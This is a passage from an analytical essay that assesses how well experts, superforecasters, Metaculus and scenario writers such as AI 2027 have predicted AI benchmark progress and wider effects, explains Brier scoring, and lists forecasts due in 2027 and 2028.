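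Experts with more conventional credentials have been more cautious. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), AI experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) gave it 2.3%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level scores in July 2025. FRI now runs a regular panel, and in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. In another 2026 report, FRI said recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

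Forecasts on the site Metaculus moved the other way for a time. At the end of 2024, the median date for the first general AI system was 2031. In July 2026 it was October 2032, although the models had kept improving quickly. The July 2026 forecast predates METR's report on Anthropic.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, shows how unstable forecast dates can be. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. When asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. The answers show that researchers have shortened their timelines, but the dates themselves deserve little weight.

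Surveys also tend to attract people who already take the question seriously. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31% of the people invited answered one of the surveys Nick Bostrom used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and that about 68% of respondents came from conferences the pollsters ran.

### Too cautious about tests, too bold about effects?

A common view is that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores but overestimate AI's effects on the world. These cases support it only in part.

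On tests of ability, forecasters were clearly too cautious about Cybench, OSWorld, the Mathematical Olympiad and Diplomacy. The AI Digest's forecasters were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but both they and *AI 2027* were too bold about SWE-bench. Some public figures were far bolder. Two examples from *2025 in AI predictions* did not come true. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2025, and the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year.

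Epoch AI read some respondents' reasons and found that those who underestimated Cybench scores often argued that the problems looked hard, without extending the existing trend. Some also expected companies to avoid reporting scores that would make their models look dangerous. A benchmark's difficulty for people is a poor guide to how long AI models will take to solve it, since companies can train models directly for tasks that a computer can check.

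Forecasts of wider effects were wrong in both directions. Revenue grew 4.8-fold in 2025 from a corrected starting point of about $6.4 billion, but many respondents had expected two- or threefold growth. Forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. Predictions about public opinion and politics were more often too bold. *AI 2027* predicted that the Chinese government would bring its AI projects together by mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project found no sign of this. The project considers its forecast of public attention to AI its biggest error, though the survey it used to measure attention may be a poor guide.

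A more accurate generalisation might be that forecasters have been too cautious where companies could respond quickly, by training for a benchmark or selling a product, and too bold where many other people had to change their minds. American chip restrictions are an exception, because the government acted about a year and a half sooner than Kokotajlo expected. There are so few cases that other generalisations would fit them too.

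AI may improve more slowly at work that a computer can't check. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. A forecaster who correctly predicts the next benchmark score can still be wrong about how soon AI will do this kind of research.

### What a fair score needs

Few of these forecasts had all three things needed to score them fairly: a question that stayed the same, a stated probability, and a simple rule to compare them with.

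Forecasts can become impossible to score when the measure they refer to changes. The AI Digest had also asked about OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category from its framework. Conditional forecasts can have the same problem. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so their prediction for 2027 couldn't be judged right or wrong if AI companies paused for a long time.

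If a forecast includes a probability p, a common measure of its error is the Brier score:

(p − result)²

A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The median forecasts that three of OpenAI's risk ratings would rise were 60%, 30% and 65%. All three rose, so the average score is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.12) / 3, or about 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad scores 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. A single question can make a good forecaster look bad, so a fair comparison needs many questions.

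Scenarios like *AI 2027* don't assign probabilities to most of their details, so the project grades them by pace instead. Vague warnings can't be scored at all. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, on a "reasonable chance" of a catastrophe or the overthrow of a government within six months. He could have meant 5% or 40%, so if nothing of the kind happens by May 2027, readers won't know how wrong he was.

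The people whose models gave METR's result less than a 4% chance are now using adjusted versions of those models to predict 2027. Their record is a reason to use wider ranges than they give. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that past predictive failures are not what matters now. He is right about safety planning, because planners have to deal with whatever comes next.

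### Disagreements about history

Fisher and Severini argue that better data won't settle the dispute over whether AI will transform society, because the dispute is mainly about how technology and history work. They call those who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and their opponents "sceptics". Strong transformationalists think the transformation is inevitable, while weak ones think it is probable. Weak sceptics think others have chosen the wrong model, and strong sceptics doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology decades ahead.

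Fisher and Severini argue that both sides must answer three questions that science can't settle: whether intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, how far ahead predictions can reach, and whether innovations will appear faster than bottlenecks. Kurzweil, for example, thought he and Modis disagreed only about when the S-curves would level off. Fisher and Severini criticise Modis as well, because treating S-curves as a law of nature assumes the pattern he wants to show.

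Fisher and Severini are persuasive about forecasts that cover centuries, where one can fit almost any curve, but less so about the next few years. Whether AI companies can keep speeding up their research with the same growth in staff and computing power is an empirical question, even if a person's view of history affects the answer they expect. Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, before METR or anyone else had tried to measure this inside a company.

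They also warn that belief in the transformation can help bring it about. If companies and governments think advanced AI is inevitable, they will race to build it first. This complicates forecasting, because a widely believed forecast can change how much money goes into AI.

### What should change people's minds

Several forecasts will soon be due.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| February 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher, the median of the AI Futures model after fitting it to METR's report |
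| About April 2027 | AI completes month-long tasks half the time, if the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months |
| End of 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher, which Lifland and colleagues think likely and Mowshowitz puts at somewhat under 50% |
| End of 2027 | AI that can automate all white-collar work, to which Lifland and colleagues give 35% to 65% |
| Mid-2028 | Superhuman AI Researcher, from extending the speed-ups that workers report |

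The second row uses a 167-hour working month and starts from GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour time horizon. If the time horizon reaches a month on schedule, people who expect an early plateau should change their minds. That result would not be evidence of compounding, because the existing exponential trend already predicts it.

People who expect progress to compound should become less confident if METR repeats its measurement at Anthropic over the next few models and still finds a speed-up of about 1.9 times. They should also take seriously economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano's finding, reported in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR doesn't think computing power was the cause, but outsiders can't check the redacted evidence. According to Mother Jones, Cotra agrees that the debate urgently needs more and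 better evidence.

Sceptics should change their minds if the speed-up keeps rising while staff and computing power grow no faster than before. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, though METR wasn't confident about this. Success on messier work would be even stronger evidence against the sceptics. For example, AI might design an evaluation that METR's staff want to use, or the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time might rise from about 16 minutes to several hours.
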